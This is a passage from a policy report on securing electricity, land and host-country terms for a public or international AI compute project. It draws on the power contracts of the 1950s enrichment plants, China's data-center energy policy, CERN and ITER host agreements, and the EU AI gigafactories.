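The commission divided Paducah's power supply between a public supplier and a private one. TVA would build the Shawnee coal station nearby. Electric Energy, Inc., a company formed by private utilities, would build another across the Ohio River at Joppa, Illinois. In May 1951 the company agreed to supply 500 MW of the 1,000 MW that Paducah then needed, according to a *Power Agreement* (1987) between the company and the government.

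TIME reported a lecture in which TVA's chairman, Gordon Clapp, described the resulting "race." He said Joppa was supposed to start three months before Shawnee, but Shawnee's first unit was running before Joppa had started. Electric Energy had raised its cost estimate from $126 to $184 per kilowatt, he said, while TVA was keeping within its estimate of $147.50. Clapp had an obvious interest in making TVA look good, but TVA's dates support his claim about speed. TVA authorized the first four units in January 1951 and started the first in April 1953. It also saved design work by basing most of the plant on an earlier one, Widows Creek.

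Supplying power to Portsmouth was a bigger job. Fifteen private power companies formed the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation (OVEC) in October 1952, and two weeks later it signed a 25-year contract with the commission. OVEC planned 2,200 MW of capacity, of which the commission would use 1,800 MW, according to TIME. The companies put in $20 million of their own money and planned to raise $420 million through bonds and notes.

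| Power station | Builder | Enrichment plant | Size when complete | First unit running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shawnee | TVA | Paducah | Ten units | April 1953 |
| Joppa | Electric Energy, Inc. | Paducah | 1,104 MW | 1953 |
| Kyger Creek | OVEC | Portsmouth | 1,086 MW | 1955 |
| Clifty Creek | OVEC | Portsmouth | 1,304 MW | 1955 |

Industrial Info Resources' *Electric Energy Invests Millions to Upgrade Illinois Power Plant* (2008) gives the size of Joppa, and OVEC gives the sizes of the two Portsmouth stations. According to OVEC, Kyger Creek and Clifty Creek were the largest power plants private industry had ever built. The last unit at Clifty Creek started in 1956. TVA was also building coal stations elsewhere, including Kingston, near Oak Ridge, which TVA (1964) describes as its fifth steam plant project.

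### How the contracts worked

OVEC planned to borrow about 95 percent of the money it needed. Lenders probably accepted this because the government had promised to buy most of the electricity for 25 years. The contract listed Portsmouth's expected demand by date, from 0.8 MW in October 1952 to 1,800 MW in November 1956, so OVEC knew how fast it had to build.

During construction, the utilities behind OVEC would supply Portsmouth with up to 465 MW from their other power plants. They would also provide backup power if OVEC's units broke down. In return, they could buy any electricity the enrichment plant did not need. The commission agreed to help the utilities get priority for equipment.

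In 1954 Congress added a provision on electricity contracts for the enrichment plants to the Atomic Energy Act. The U.S. Code's *Electric utility contracts* allows contracts of up to 25 years for Oak Ridge, Paducah and Portsmouth, and exempts them from some of the usual limits on committing money before Congress approves it. The Atomic Energy Commission could cancel a contract if it paid the resulting costs. When the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) supplied the plants, the commission could also pay another company to replace the power for TVA's other customers.

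The provision is still in force, and DOE has inherited the commission's role. DOE is now offering some land at the three sites to private AI developers, and it might try to use the provision to power a public AI campus at one of the sites. But Congress wrote the provision for the commission's installations, and a court might not count a data center as one.

DOE gave notice in September 2000 that it was canceling its contract for OVEC's electricity, and the contract ended in April 2003. Since then, all of OVEC's capacity has been available to its sponsoring utilities.

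### The share of national electricity

Gosling's *The Manhattan Project*, a DOE history, cannot be right that Oak Ridge was using one-seventh of all the power produced in the United States at the end of the war. One-seventh of average national generation would have been about 4,400 MW, well above TVA's entire capacity.

Reed traced the claim to the memoirs of Kenneth Nichols, the officer in charge of the Manhattan District, and checked it against generation records. Oak Ridge used about 200 million kilowatt-hours in August 1945, or about 0.9 percent of the roughly 22.7 billion the country generated in an average month. Reed suspects that Nichols meant a share of TVA's capacity, since Oak Ridge's 310 MW of connections equaled about one-eighth of it. Including Hanford's use would raise the national share somewhat, but it would still be far below one-seventh.

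The share was much higher in the 1950s. By 1957, the Atomic Energy Commission used 6.7 percent of US electricity, according to a passage from the historian Richard Rhodes's *Dark Sun* quoted in the online reading notes *Making of the Atomic Bomb; Dark Sun*. Both figures can be right because the commission had expanded so much. Portsmouth's planned 1,800 MW alone was almost seven times Oak Ridge's average load in August 1945.

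That is a larger share than all US data centers used in 2023. A public AI project that used 6.7 percent of the electricity supply implied by DOE's forecast for 2028 would draw about 35 GW.

### Diverted power and new power

The commission relied mainly on new construction. At Portsmouth, the 465 MW from the utilities' other plants equaled about a quarter of the full 1,800 MW, and OVEC needed it only until its own stations were ready. Those stations had more capacity than the enrichment plant was expected to use, so they could also supply some electricity to the region's other customers.

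A government that builds new power stations for its own project may avoid cutting off other electricity customers, but it leaves less equipment and material for everyone else. Rhodes writes that the enrichment expansion and the commission's other new production complexes required more than 11 percent of annual US nickel production and 34 percent of stainless steel.

### How well the comparison fits AI

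The enrichment program had no private competitors. The government controlled the material and owned the plants, and companies such as General Electric worked for it as suppliers. The Atomic Energy Commission only needed to get enough power for itself, while a public AI project would also have to outgrow the private AI labs. The program is therefore a good precedent for giving a public project priority access to power, but it offers almost no evidence about denying power to competitors.

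Private companies can now also make the kind of large, long-term commitment that was the commission's main tool. In the 1950s few private customers could have promised to buy 1,800 MW for 25 years. Technology companies now make commitments of that size, such as OpenAI's lease at Portsmouth and Amazon's contract with the Susquehanna nuclear plant. Federal backing might still make borrowing easier, as it probably did for OVEC.

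AI demand is harder to predict than Portsmouth's was. OVEC's schedule spanned 49 months. At its recent pace, the computing capacity of the largest AI data center would grow 128-fold in that time, partly through better chips. A public project that contracted for a fixed amount of power could find that amount far too small by the time the stations opened. Wartime Oak Ridge is a better guide here, because its planners had to keep adding connections as their estimates rose.

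The Manhattan District also benefited from an economy already under wartime controls. The War Production Board was rating orders, allocating metals and setting factory schedules before the project needed any of this, so Groves only had to get the project a higher priority in that system. A president can still issue priority orders under the Defense Production Act, but would have to build much of the administration needed to manage them on that scale.

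Building a power plant would probably take longer now. TVA had Shawnee's first unit running 27 months after authorizing it, and did not have to prepare an environmental impact statement because Congress did not pass NEPA until 1969. The backlog for large gas turbines would also delay a new plant, unless the project had a priority rating.

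## China's direction of power and computing

Wartime controls let the Manhattan District put its orders ahead of almost everyone else's. China's government has comparable authority over electricity and land in peacetime. So far it has used that authority to influence where data centers are built and which chips they run on. It is not known to have held back private AI companies to help a state project.

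### Who decides on power and land

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, drafts China's five-year plans and sets the fees for using the grid. It also oversees the National Energy Administration, which regulates the power industry. China has no independent commission like FERC that could reject a connection rule for favoring a government project.

The central government owns the two companies that run most of the grid. China Southern Power Grid serves the far south, and State Grid serves most of the rest. State Grid plans to invest up to 4 trillion yuan (about $590 billion) between 2026 and 2030, 40 percent more than in the previous five years, according to the IEA's *15th Five-Year Plan for Power Grid Development* (2026).

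The state owns all urban land, and city governments sell the right to use it for a fixed term, so they can offer or refuse a site to a data center.

For years the central government has set targets for each province's energy use, and it is now replacing these targets with limits on carbon emissions. Officials review the energy use of large projects before construction starts. A province near its limit has a reason to turn away data centers, which use a lot of electricity and employ few people.

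China's central government has tried to coordinate decisions about computing, power and land. Its 2021 plan for national computing hubs, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, called for joint policy on networks, land, energy use, water and electricity. An energy plan from June 2026 calls for officials to coordinate energy supply with the construction of computing facilities, according to 每日经济新闻's *两部门：统筹能源资源配置与算力设施建设 推动算电协同一体化发展* (2026). But provinces compete for investment, and their officials have often approved projects that were not needed for the national plan.

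### East Data West Computing

In 2022 about 80 percent of China's computing capacity was in the east, while 70 percent of its renewable energy was in the west. That year the NDRC launched East Data West Computing, a program to send more computing work inland. Training and storage could move west, but services that need an instant response would stay near their users.

The Eastern Data, Western Compute program has eight hubs, with ten clusters of data centers. Four hubs are in remote or less developed areas (Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia). The other four cover the Beijing region, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, the Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macau area, and Chengdu and Chongqing. ChinaTalk writers Irene and Nick point out in *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake* that the program therefore always included the outskirts of the richest eastern cities.

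Data centers in the hubs must meet efficiency rules based on power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling and other equipment add 20 percent to the computing equipment's use. At launch, hub data centers had to achieve a PUE of 1.20 to 1.25 and fill at least 65 percent of their racks, according to BestHub.

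In July 2024 the Chinese government's *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, an action plan for greener data centers, made the hubs a "rigid constraint" on where to build. It set these targets and restrictions:

- hub regions should get more than 60 percent of all new computing capacity by the end of 2025
- data centers nationwide should fill at least 60 percent of their racks and have an average PUE below 1.5 by the same date
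- cities with data centers that have been open for a year should generally not plan new large ones if less than half of the existing racks are full

The rules for new data centers in the hubs have since tightened to require at least 80 percent green power and a PUE of 1.1 or less, according to an investor report summarized in 中财网's *算电协同升格国家战略 绿电直连引爆新基建估值* (2026). The PUE limit would be difficult for many operators to meet, because new hub centers have generally achieved 1.2 to 1.3, according to 经济日报's *数据中心建设强化“算电协同”* (2026).

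Distance limits what the western sites can do. Data takes about 50 milliseconds to travel between Hami, in the far west, and Chongqing, but real-time uses such as autonomous driving need 30 or less (China Daily, 2026). Three state companies, including China Southern Power Grid and China Telecom, are building a system that would move flexible computing jobs to places with plenty of wind or solar power. They expect to finish it by June 2027 (林, 2026, *国家队组团推动“算力跟着绿电走”*). Moving a whole job to one distant site is much easier than training a single model across several sites.

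### How Ningxia supplies its data centers

Ningxia, a small region in the northwest, is an example of how the state can combine its powers. Officials assigned 1.5 GW of wind and 0.5 GW of solar capacity to the data centers around Zhongwei. The solar farm sends its electricity to a nearby computing park over four dedicated lines, and the wind power travels through the public grid. The project started operating in May 2026, according to 赵 (2026), *算力与绿电共舞*, in the official newspaper Ningxia Daily.

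State Grid's local company built its network ahead of demand. Five large substations now supply the area, and each data center can have a main and a backup connection. The company promises to connect customers as soon as they sign up. Data center owners buy renewable power under multi-year contracts, and a pilot program encourages them to run less urgent work around midday, when solar output is highest.

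But Ningxia still has little AI computing by American standards. The region's 17 data center companies reached a peak load of 467 MW in the first eight months of 2026, less than half of New Carlisle's IT power. Zhongwei's wind and solar plants alone generate more than 16 terawatt-hours a year, or about 1.8 GW on average. Other industries and provinces use much of that electricity, but the region could probably power far more computing than it has.

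Inner Mongolia has gone further in connecting data centers directly to power plants. At Horinger, the state company Huadian built 360 MW of wind and solar with its own line to a data center project, covering 43 percent of the project's electricity. Two more phases should raise that share to over 86 percent, according to *算电协同（上）* (杨 and 张, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua.

### Idle data centers and the correction

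By 2024 China had 633 large data centers under the program, according to *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, published in The Strategist by the Australian think tank ASPI. Many local governments had built data centers for customers who never came. Shaanxi, which was not a hub, built 22 large data centers in the hope of becoming one.

Some data centers in western China operate at only 20 to 30 percent of capacity. The ASPI Strategist compares this with the official target of 60 percent, but the two figures may measure different things. The Beijing municipal government's glossary, *名词解释*, defines the official rate as the share of racks in use, so a data center can meet the target while its servers do very little work.

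One center that missed the target stands more than 20 kilometers outside a western city, where land is cheap and the air is cool. Fewer than half of its racks had servers, and those servers ran at less than 30 percent of capacity. The center cost over 30 million yuan ($4.4 million) a year to run. Irene and Nick cite this case from a state newspaper. The newspaper also counted nearly 150 AI computing centers in operation in late 2024 and almost 400 more planned or under construction.

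Remote data centers also had trouble getting skilled workers and fast fiber connections, and some had ordinary servers when customers wanted AI chips. Private operators could still find customers. At the end of 2025, customers of VNET, for example, were using 70 percent of its 889 MW of wholesale capacity.

The NDRC responded by reviewing the sector and restricting new projects. By 2025 developers and local governments had abandoned more than 100 projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023, according to Tom's Hardware. President Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and new energy vehicles. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China argues in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that the five-year plan that began in 2026 reasserts central authority over where computing capacity goes.

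Data centers may still be moving west. Morgan Stanley expects remote regions to account for about 70 percent of new orders, with 2.4 GW in 2026 and 3.3 GW in 2027, China Daily reports. But eastern provinces have so far kept most of their lead. Using 2025 data from a government research institute, Irene and Nick list Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu first among the main locations for China's chips, followed by Guizhou and Inner Mongolia.

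### Cheaper electricity for Chinese chips

In September 2025 the Chinese government banned certain Nvidia chips. Technology companies complained that chips from domestic companies such as Huawei and Cambricon used more electricity. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia then began cutting power bills by up to half for large data centers that used Chinese chips. Centers with foreign chips do not qualify, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

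China's electricity discount for big data centers is its clearest use of power prices to change what AI companies do. The discount depends on which chips a data center uses, not on who owns it. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025) lists Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, all private companies, among those that faced higher power costs.

The electricity discount is probably too small to persuade a company to give up better chips. Irene and Nick cite an estimate that electricity is only about 5 percent of the total cost of a 400 MW data center over three years. Halving the bill would save about 2.5 percent of the total, or somewhat more with less efficient chips. The ban on Nvidia's chips probably did more to change what companies bought, and the discount made the change less costly.

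Data centers in western China also get low power prices without a subsidy. Some solar projects there sell electricity for as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour (about 3 US cents), compared with up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east.

### New power plants in China and the United States

China added about ten times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025.

| | China | United States |
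|---|---|---|
| All additions, 2025 | 543 GW | 53 GW |
| Solar, 2025 | 315 GW | 27 GW |
| Wind, 2025 | 119 GW | Less than 6 GW |
| Batteries, 2025 | Counted separately | 15 GW |
| All additions, 2026 | About 270 GW by the end of October | 86 GW planned for the year, including 24 GW of batteries |

The Chinese total for 2025 comes from Mercom India's *China Installed 1.2 TW of Solar, 650 GW of Wind Capacity*, and the solar and wind figures come from pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). The 2026 figure is the increase in the official total from December to October, when it reached 4,160 GW, according to 每日经济新闻's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026). The US figures come from the EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026).

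China's lead is shrinking. Its solar additions fell by 66 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Mercom India's *China's Solar Capacity Tops 1.27 TW but Capacity Additions Drop 66%*. Carbon Brief's *Chart* (2026) explains that the government had stopped guaranteeing new solar and wind projects a fixed price.

These figures are also for nameplate capacity, which wind and solar plants reach only in good conditions. Wind and solar made up 47.3 percent of China's capacity at the end of 2025 but only 22 percent of its electricity output that year, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). On average, those plants produced about a sixth of their nameplate capacity. At that rate, the 434 GW of wind and solar that China added in 2025 would average about 70 GW, with no solar output at night.

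Large American solar farms do better, averaging about a quarter of their capacity, partly because many are in sunnier places. Comparing nameplate capacity therefore overstates China's lead. China has about three times the generating capacity of the United States but produces only about 2.4 times as much electricity. The 2.4 figure compares China's use in 2025 with a US government forecast of about 4,390 terawatt-hours for 2026, as reported by EconoTimes (2026).

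Even so, China has a large lead in plants that can run when the weather is poor. Excluding wind and solar, it added about 109 GW in 2025, mostly coal, while the United States added about 5 GW, excluding batteries as well. China's plants could also produce more. From January to October 2026 they ran for the equivalent of only 2,406 hours at full power, about a third of the time available and 214 hours fewer than a year earlier.

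### Has the government favored its own project?

China's nearest equivalent to a public AI project is a national network of data centers. According to Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026), the government is preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on it over five years. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the sites, and at least 80 percent of the chips would be Chinese.

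The network is less ambitious than its price suggests. In January 2025, officials had already projected investment of about 2 trillion yuan, according to Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026). Over five years, that is about $60 billion a year, while the largest US cloud companies expect to invest $760 billion in 2026. The network is meant to spread AI through areas such as health care, transport and city management, according to TelecomTV's *China turns to telcos to manage $295bn AI infrastructure plan*. It could also support frontier training, but its reported aims don't include overtaking China's private labs.

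No known rule gives this network electricity ahead of Alibaba, ByteDance or DeepSeek, three of the private companies that develop China's leading models. The five-year plan encourages organizations to use public cloud services, which Schaefer expects to bring more customers to Alibaba and Huawei. In the same forum, Ben Murphy of Georgetown University notes that the plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose how to carry out state-funded technology projects.

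The evidence suggests that the Chinese government wants to steer the whole industry, both state-owned and private. It may need a rival public project less than the US government would, because it can influence private companies through regulators, loans and the companies' internal Communist Party committees. But a city could refuse a private lab a site or a grid connection without outsiders learning of it.

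### Abundant power and scarce chips

Elon Musk has suggested that China's abundant energy could help it win the AI race. Trivium China (2025) made a more limited case for the same advantage. Huawei's chips are individually weaker than Nvidia's, so Huawei links more of them together, and cheap electricity makes the extra power use affordable. Trivium China expects construction of AI data centers to speed up sharply once China can get enough chips.

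Until then, chips are the tighter limit. Irene and Nick call export controls on semiconductors the main obstacle to China's computing ambitions. Schaefer reads the five-year plan as an attempt to get more work out of the chips China already has. 杨 and 张 estimate that China's data centers used about 170 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 1.6 percent of the country's electricity. Another estimate, in 经济日报, is 196 terawatt-hours, or 1.9 percent. Both shares are less than half the US share in 2023.

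Data centers could use more than 700 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, which would raise average demand by about 60 GW from the lower estimate for 2025. The wind and solar plants China added in 2025 can produce roughly that much on average, although other users will take most of it. Local shortages are still possible because new power lines take longer to build than data centers. In some areas, computing demand is already growing faster than the grid, according to Economic Daily (经济日报).

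Most regions currently have electricity to spare, so a public project would gain little from priority access to it. Priority access to advanced chips would help far more, and the government can use import rules and its support for domestic manufacturers to influence who gets them.

Denying power to a private lab could still harm it seriously, because it might have chips that it could not run. The lab would struggle to find another source of power within China, since it would also need official approval for land and for its own power plant, though it might rent computing abroad. But denying power would leave scarce chips idle, and the government's recent policies are meant to reduce such waste. If chip production grew enough to use up the spare electricity, control of the grid would give the government much more influence over which Chinese AI developers could expand.

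## What host states give international research facilities

An AI project run by several governments could not direct a national grid as China's government can. It would have to build on the territory of one or more members, and each host would control the land, permits and electricity there. International laboratories have worked this way since the 1950s.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, lies on the border between Switzerland and France. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, is under construction in southern France for seven members: China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The European Spallation Source (ESS), near Lund in Sweden, will produce neutrons for studying materials.

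### How a host agreement works

The founding states usually sign a treaty that creates the laboratory as an international organization. The organization then signs a host agreement with the country where it will build. The agreement covers the land, taxes, entry for foreign staff and which local laws apply on the site.

Most host agreements make the premises inviolable, so police and officials cannot enter without the director's permission. They also protect the organization from lawsuits in local courts and its property from seizure. An intergovernmental AI project with these protections would be better protected than a private lab against orders to hand over its servers.

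The tax exemption normally covers income tax and value-added tax (VAT) on large purchases, but not charges for services such as electricity. The exemption would give an AI project little advantage over private labs, because companies can usually reclaim VAT on their equipment.

Laboratories with immunity must still follow safety rules. ITER's treaty requires it to follow French law on nuclear safety, licensing and the environment. In early 2022, the French nuclear regulator withheld its approval for a key step in assembling the reactor. CERN says it formally reports to French and Swiss authorities on radiation protection.

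The facility's immunity also does not cover outside companies, so the electricity supplier, the grid company and most contractors remain subject to local law. A host could therefore keep every promise about the premises and still order the utility to cut the supply.

Some joint facilities have much less protection. ESS has a special EU legal form that exempts it from VAT, but it needed permits from a Swedish environmental court and the Swedish radiation authority. European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg, is a limited company under German law. A joint AI project with either legal form would have little immunity from its host.

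### Land, power and the host's share of the cost

CERN got most of its land free or for a nominal rent from Geneva and the French state. France's atomic energy commission provided ITER's 180 hectares for free. Land is a small part of the cost of a data center, so an AI project would gain little from free land and much more from a site that already has a strong grid connection.

CERN and ITER connect to France's 400-kilovolt network, the highest voltage in the country. For ITER, the host side was responsible for bringing power to the edge of the site. This required only about a kilometer of new line because an existing one served the research center next door. Beyond the French connection, CERN runs its own network of more than 100 substations and 500 km of high-voltage cable (Sapountzoglou, 2025, *Energy activities at CERN*). Switzerland provides CERN with a backup connection of limited capacity.

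| Facility | Electricity demand | Host's share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| CERN | About 200 MW at peak | France pays about 13% of members' contributions |
| ITER | 110 MW, rising to 620 MW for up to 30 seconds (planned) | The EU pays about 46% of construction |
| ESS | About 30 MW on average (planned) | Sweden and Denmark pay 47.5% of construction |

France's 13 percent comes from CERN's scale of contributions for 2026. CERN bases these shares on national income, so Germany pays about 20 percent, more than France, without hosting the laboratory. ITER and ESS are better guides to what a host might be asked to contribute to a new project. At the typical cost given by Epoch AI, a host that paid 46 percent of the cost of a campus with 1 GW of servers would contribute about $20 billion.

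Hosting has not guaranteed CERN cheap electricity. In 2022, CERN bought 70 to 75 percent of its supply at a regulated French tariff for nuclear power, according to Physics World. The tariff scheme required the French utility EDF to sell 100 terawatt-hours a year to competing suppliers at €42 per megawatt-hour, so many other customers benefited too.

The Connexion's *Electricity bills* reports that the tariff ended at the start of 2026. pv magazine's *French government, EDF agree on €70 MWh for nuclear power* (2023) reports that the government and EDF had agreed on a new average price of €70 per MWh. If CERN paid that for the electricity it used to buy at the tariff, its bill would rise by about €26 million a year. The same increase on all the electricity for a 1 GW campus would cost about €245 million a year, far less than the $4.8 billion a year that would be lost if its chips sat idle.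 An AI project should therefore bargain harder for a guaranteed supply than for a low price.

CERN's electricity supply comes from France, which also limits its choice of producers. It signed three contracts for solar power, and Sapountzoglou notes that the producers had to be in France. The contracts should supply about a tenth of CERN's electricity needs when the accelerators are running.

### How CERN cut its running time in 2022

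In 2022, Europe lost much of its Russian gas and France had to shut many of its reactors for repairs. For the first time in decades, France imported more electricity than it exported. CERN ended that year's run on November 28, two weeks early, and ran its accelerators 20 percent less in 2023, according to CERN (2022).

The early stop saved about 35 gigawatt-hours, and CERN expected the 2023 reduction to save about 70 (CERN's environment report for 2021–2022). The laboratory used 1,215 gigawatt-hours in 2022, so cutting a fifth of the planned running time in 2023 was expected to save only about 6 percent of a year's electricity.

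On November 2, 2022, CERN agreed that EDF could ask it to reduce demand for three to six hours at a time, with two days' notice. CERN promised to try to accept up to three such requests a week until the accelerators stopped for the winter. It also warned that its French supply could be cut off at short notice, leaving it on a Swiss backup that could not run the accelerators. If both supplies failed, diesel generators could keep essential services and part of the data center running for up to two days.

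Even a short reduction in power could have led to a much longer loss of running time. Putting all the main accelerators on standby would save 70 to 90 MW, but restarting them would take 12 to 16 hours, according to CERN's *Energy crisis update* (2022). Three interruptions a week could therefore have taken up about a third of the running time. A data center that regularly saved its training progress could restart much faster.

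CERN described the cuts as part of its social responsibility, and there is no sign that France ordered them. They also saved money when electricity was expensive. The episode is weak evidence that a host would cut off an international project by force. It does show that a shortage in the host country can slow such a project, even one with free land, immunity and connections to two countries.

### CERN beside a 1 GW campus

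A 1 GW campus would need about five times CERN's peak demand of roughly 200 MW. The ratio is higher over a full year because CERN does not always run at full power. It used 1,290 gigawatt-hours in 2024, according to its environment report for 2023–2024. A campus drawing 1 GW all year would use 8,760 gigawatt-hours, nearly seven times as much.

An AI project would also be harder for the host to supply in winter. CERN's accelerators normally stop for several weeks then, when French electricity demand is highest and hardest to meet. An AI project's operators would want to run its chips all winter, which would add to that peak.

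CERN also grows slowly. It plans to limit its electricity use to 1,500 gigawatt-hours a year by 2030, about 16 percent more than in 2024. An AI project trying to keep up with the largest private campuses might have to double its computing capacity every seven months. It would repeatedly need new grid capacity and permits from its host, which could ask for something in return each time.

### The EU's AI gigafactories

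The closest current equivalent to a joint AI project is the EU's plan for up to seven "AI gigafactories", large data centers for training and running advanced models. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the EU body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, is organizing the selection. Private companies will mostly own and operate the sites, and the EU and its member states will buy part of the sites' computing time.

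EuroHPC's preliminary plan divided the program into medium and large gigafactories, with size measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022 (EuroHPC JU, *Info session AI Gigafactories*, 2026).

| | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips in the first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips at full size | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money secured for each | €100 million | €200 million |
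| Further EU money expected for each | €400 million | €800 million |

All seven together would have at least 600,000 H100 equivalents at full size. A French group plans a 200 MW site with more than 288,000 H100 equivalents, according to The Next Web's *French companies bid $10bn for one of the EU’s five planned AI*. At that ratio, 600,000 would need about 420 MW, less than half the IT power of New Carlisle alone.

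The budget would allow somewhat more. The EU hopes to raise €30 billion, including €20 billion from companies. At Epoch AI's typical cost, the full €30 billion would buy roughly 0.8 GW of server capacity. But only about €1 billion was committed at launch, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026). Most of the public money depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

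### Who is offering sites and power

An earlier call for interest drew 76 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries, according to Renewable Energy Industry. The table lists some of the plans that were public by late 2026, which may not all become final bids.

| Country or region | Proposed sites | Planned power | Public involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Not given | 200 MW | EDF would supply electricity and grid connections |
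| Spain | Móra la Nova | 54 MW, expandable to 179 MW | A state investment company is a partner |
| Portugal | Sines | Not given | The national development bank is steering the bid |
| Bavaria, Germany | Near Schweinfurt | Not given | The state government leads the bid |
| Nordic and Baltic countries | Oulu, Iru, Valmiera and a site in Sweden | Not given | Private companies lead the bid |

Lockwood describes the Spanish and Bavarian plans, and NEI Magazine describes EDF's role in the French one. Portugal offers up to €200 million for computing time, as well as a site with undersea cables, a deep-water port and power (The Portugal Brief, *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid*, 2026). Nokia, Telia and three other companies want to run the Nordic and Baltic sites as one gigafactory (Stan, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, 2026).

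EuroHPC had not announced any winners of its AI gigafactory tender by early December 2026. Bids for the large gigafactories were due on December 3. In November, EuroHPC moved the deadline for the medium ones to February 4, 2027, to give member states time to finish their budgets and commit money (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). It had planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months (EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026)). The first sites might therefore open in the second half of 2028, and the medium ones possibly later.

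Bidders have to show that they have enough power. According to EuroHPC JU's FAQ, the public contribution can pay for chips, cooling and networking, but not for the building or general site utilities. A bidding consortium will therefore probably have to pay for its own grid connection or persuade its host to help.

### How much control the public partners get

The EU can cover up to 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, and the host state must at least match the EU's contribution, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026). Funders receive computing time in proportion to what they pay. If the EU and the host state each paid 17 percent, together they would get about a third of the computing time, equivalent to 68 MW of the French site's 200 MW.

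The EU can give some of its computing time for free to teams that build openly available frontier models. But according to EuroHPC's preliminary plan, a consortium can also sign up a large cloud company as its main customer, so public money could help build capacity that a private competitor uses.

Member states have no role in choosing the winners, and EuroHPC has told them not to discuss the content of bids with particular consortia. This limits how much a government can favor one group, at least during the selection. Governments still influence permits and the grid, and the French government owns a company that is part of one bid.

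After the selection, the Commission and the states that provide public money will oversee each gigafactory together. Major changes in its ownership or purpose will need their approval. EU law governs the agreement, and the EU's courts settle disputes, so a host cannot simply rely on its own courts. But the agreement gives the site no immunity from national electricity rules, and local law fills any gaps in EU law.

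### Leverage before and after construction

Partners have the most bargaining power before they choose a site, because potential hosts are still competing. When Japan gave up its bid to host ITER in 2005, it secured a fifth of the project's staff positions while paying about a tenth of the cost. The 60 sites proposed for gigafactories should give the EU a similar choice of hosts.

Once the facility is built, the host has the stronger bargaining position. By Epoch AI's typical figures, 1 GW of server capacity costs $44 billion, of which about $14 billion goes on things other than computing hardware, such as the building and power equipment. The partners could move the chips but would have to leave much of the rest behind and wait for power elsewhere. The host could therefore demand more computing time, a higher electricity price or a say in which models the project trains.

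The host would also lose from a dispute, because it might have paid nearly half the facility's cost and other countries would hesitate to build there again. It is therefore less likely to cut the facility off deliberately than to make a series of smaller demands, or to put its own households and factories first in a real shortage.

### Terms that would protect the partners

The project could build in several countries so that no single host controlled all of its computing. Each site would need enough power to be useful by itself, unlike CERN's Swiss backup power supply. Splitting one training run between sites also creates technical problems, which a later section covers. The EU allows gigafactories in several countries but requires at least one full-sized site, whose host could still have considerable influence.

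A host agreement could also set the project's priority for electricity in a shortage. In its 1947 agreement with the United Nations, the United States promised to treat the needs of the UN headquarters as equal to those of essential federal agencies if public services such as electricity were interrupted. An AI project could ask its host to make the same promise and write it into the grid operator's emergency plans. The promise would be harder to keep, however, because the project would use far more electricity than an office complex.

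The agreement should also reserve grid capacity and land for expansion, so that the host cannot renegotiate each time the project grows. A host with federal land, such as the Department of Energy sites in the United States, could include an exemption from local zoning.

Requiring a host to pay compensation could discourage it from cutting the power supply. If the chips on a 1 GW campus cost $4.8 billion a year, leaving them idle would waste about $13 million a day. Courts might refuse to award such losses, but the partners could write a daily payment into the agreement and send disputes to international arbitration.

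Finally, the partners need a right to leave with their equipment. ITER's treaty lets any member except the host withdraw after ten years, but the member must still pay its share of construction. This protects the project's budget more than it helps a dissatisfied partner. Under EuroHPC's preliminary terms, a consortium could not move its chips elsewhere without the consent of EuroHPC and the states buying computing time. A joint AI project could instead agree in advance that a long power cut would automatically allow the partners to move their share of the chips to another member's site.

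## Private power plants beside the data center

A lab that cannot get electricity from the grid can generate its own, and the longer the wait for a connection, the more it gains by doing so. In northern Virginia that wait can now be seven years, according to Michael Thomas in *Bypassing the Grid*. Thomas runs Cleanview, which tracks data centers through permits, company filings and satellite images.

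### Four ways around the queue

An isolated plant has no connection to the grid. A pipeline brings gas to the site, where small turbines, piston engines or fuel cells turn it into electricity. Batteries cover the sudden swings in demand during AI training, which are too fast for engines to follow. The owner also needs spare units, because the grid can't supply power when a unit fails. The research firm Enverus estimates that a site needs generating capacity of about 1.1 times its demand if it uses engines or fuel cells, or 1.5 times if it uses large gas plants (Haubert (2026), in *Behind-the-meter generation forecast*).

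Many developers build the on-site plant first and connect to the grid later, when the plant can become the backup. Training suits this arrangement because it can resume after an interruption.

A co-located campus buys power directly from an existing plant next door. This avoids building a new plant, but other customers may lose the electricity that the existing plant used to supply. A campus with a flexible load still relies on the grid but accepts non-firm service to get connected sooner.

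The table compares these options with the grid price of $70 per megawatt-hour assumed earlier. The costs are rough estimates.

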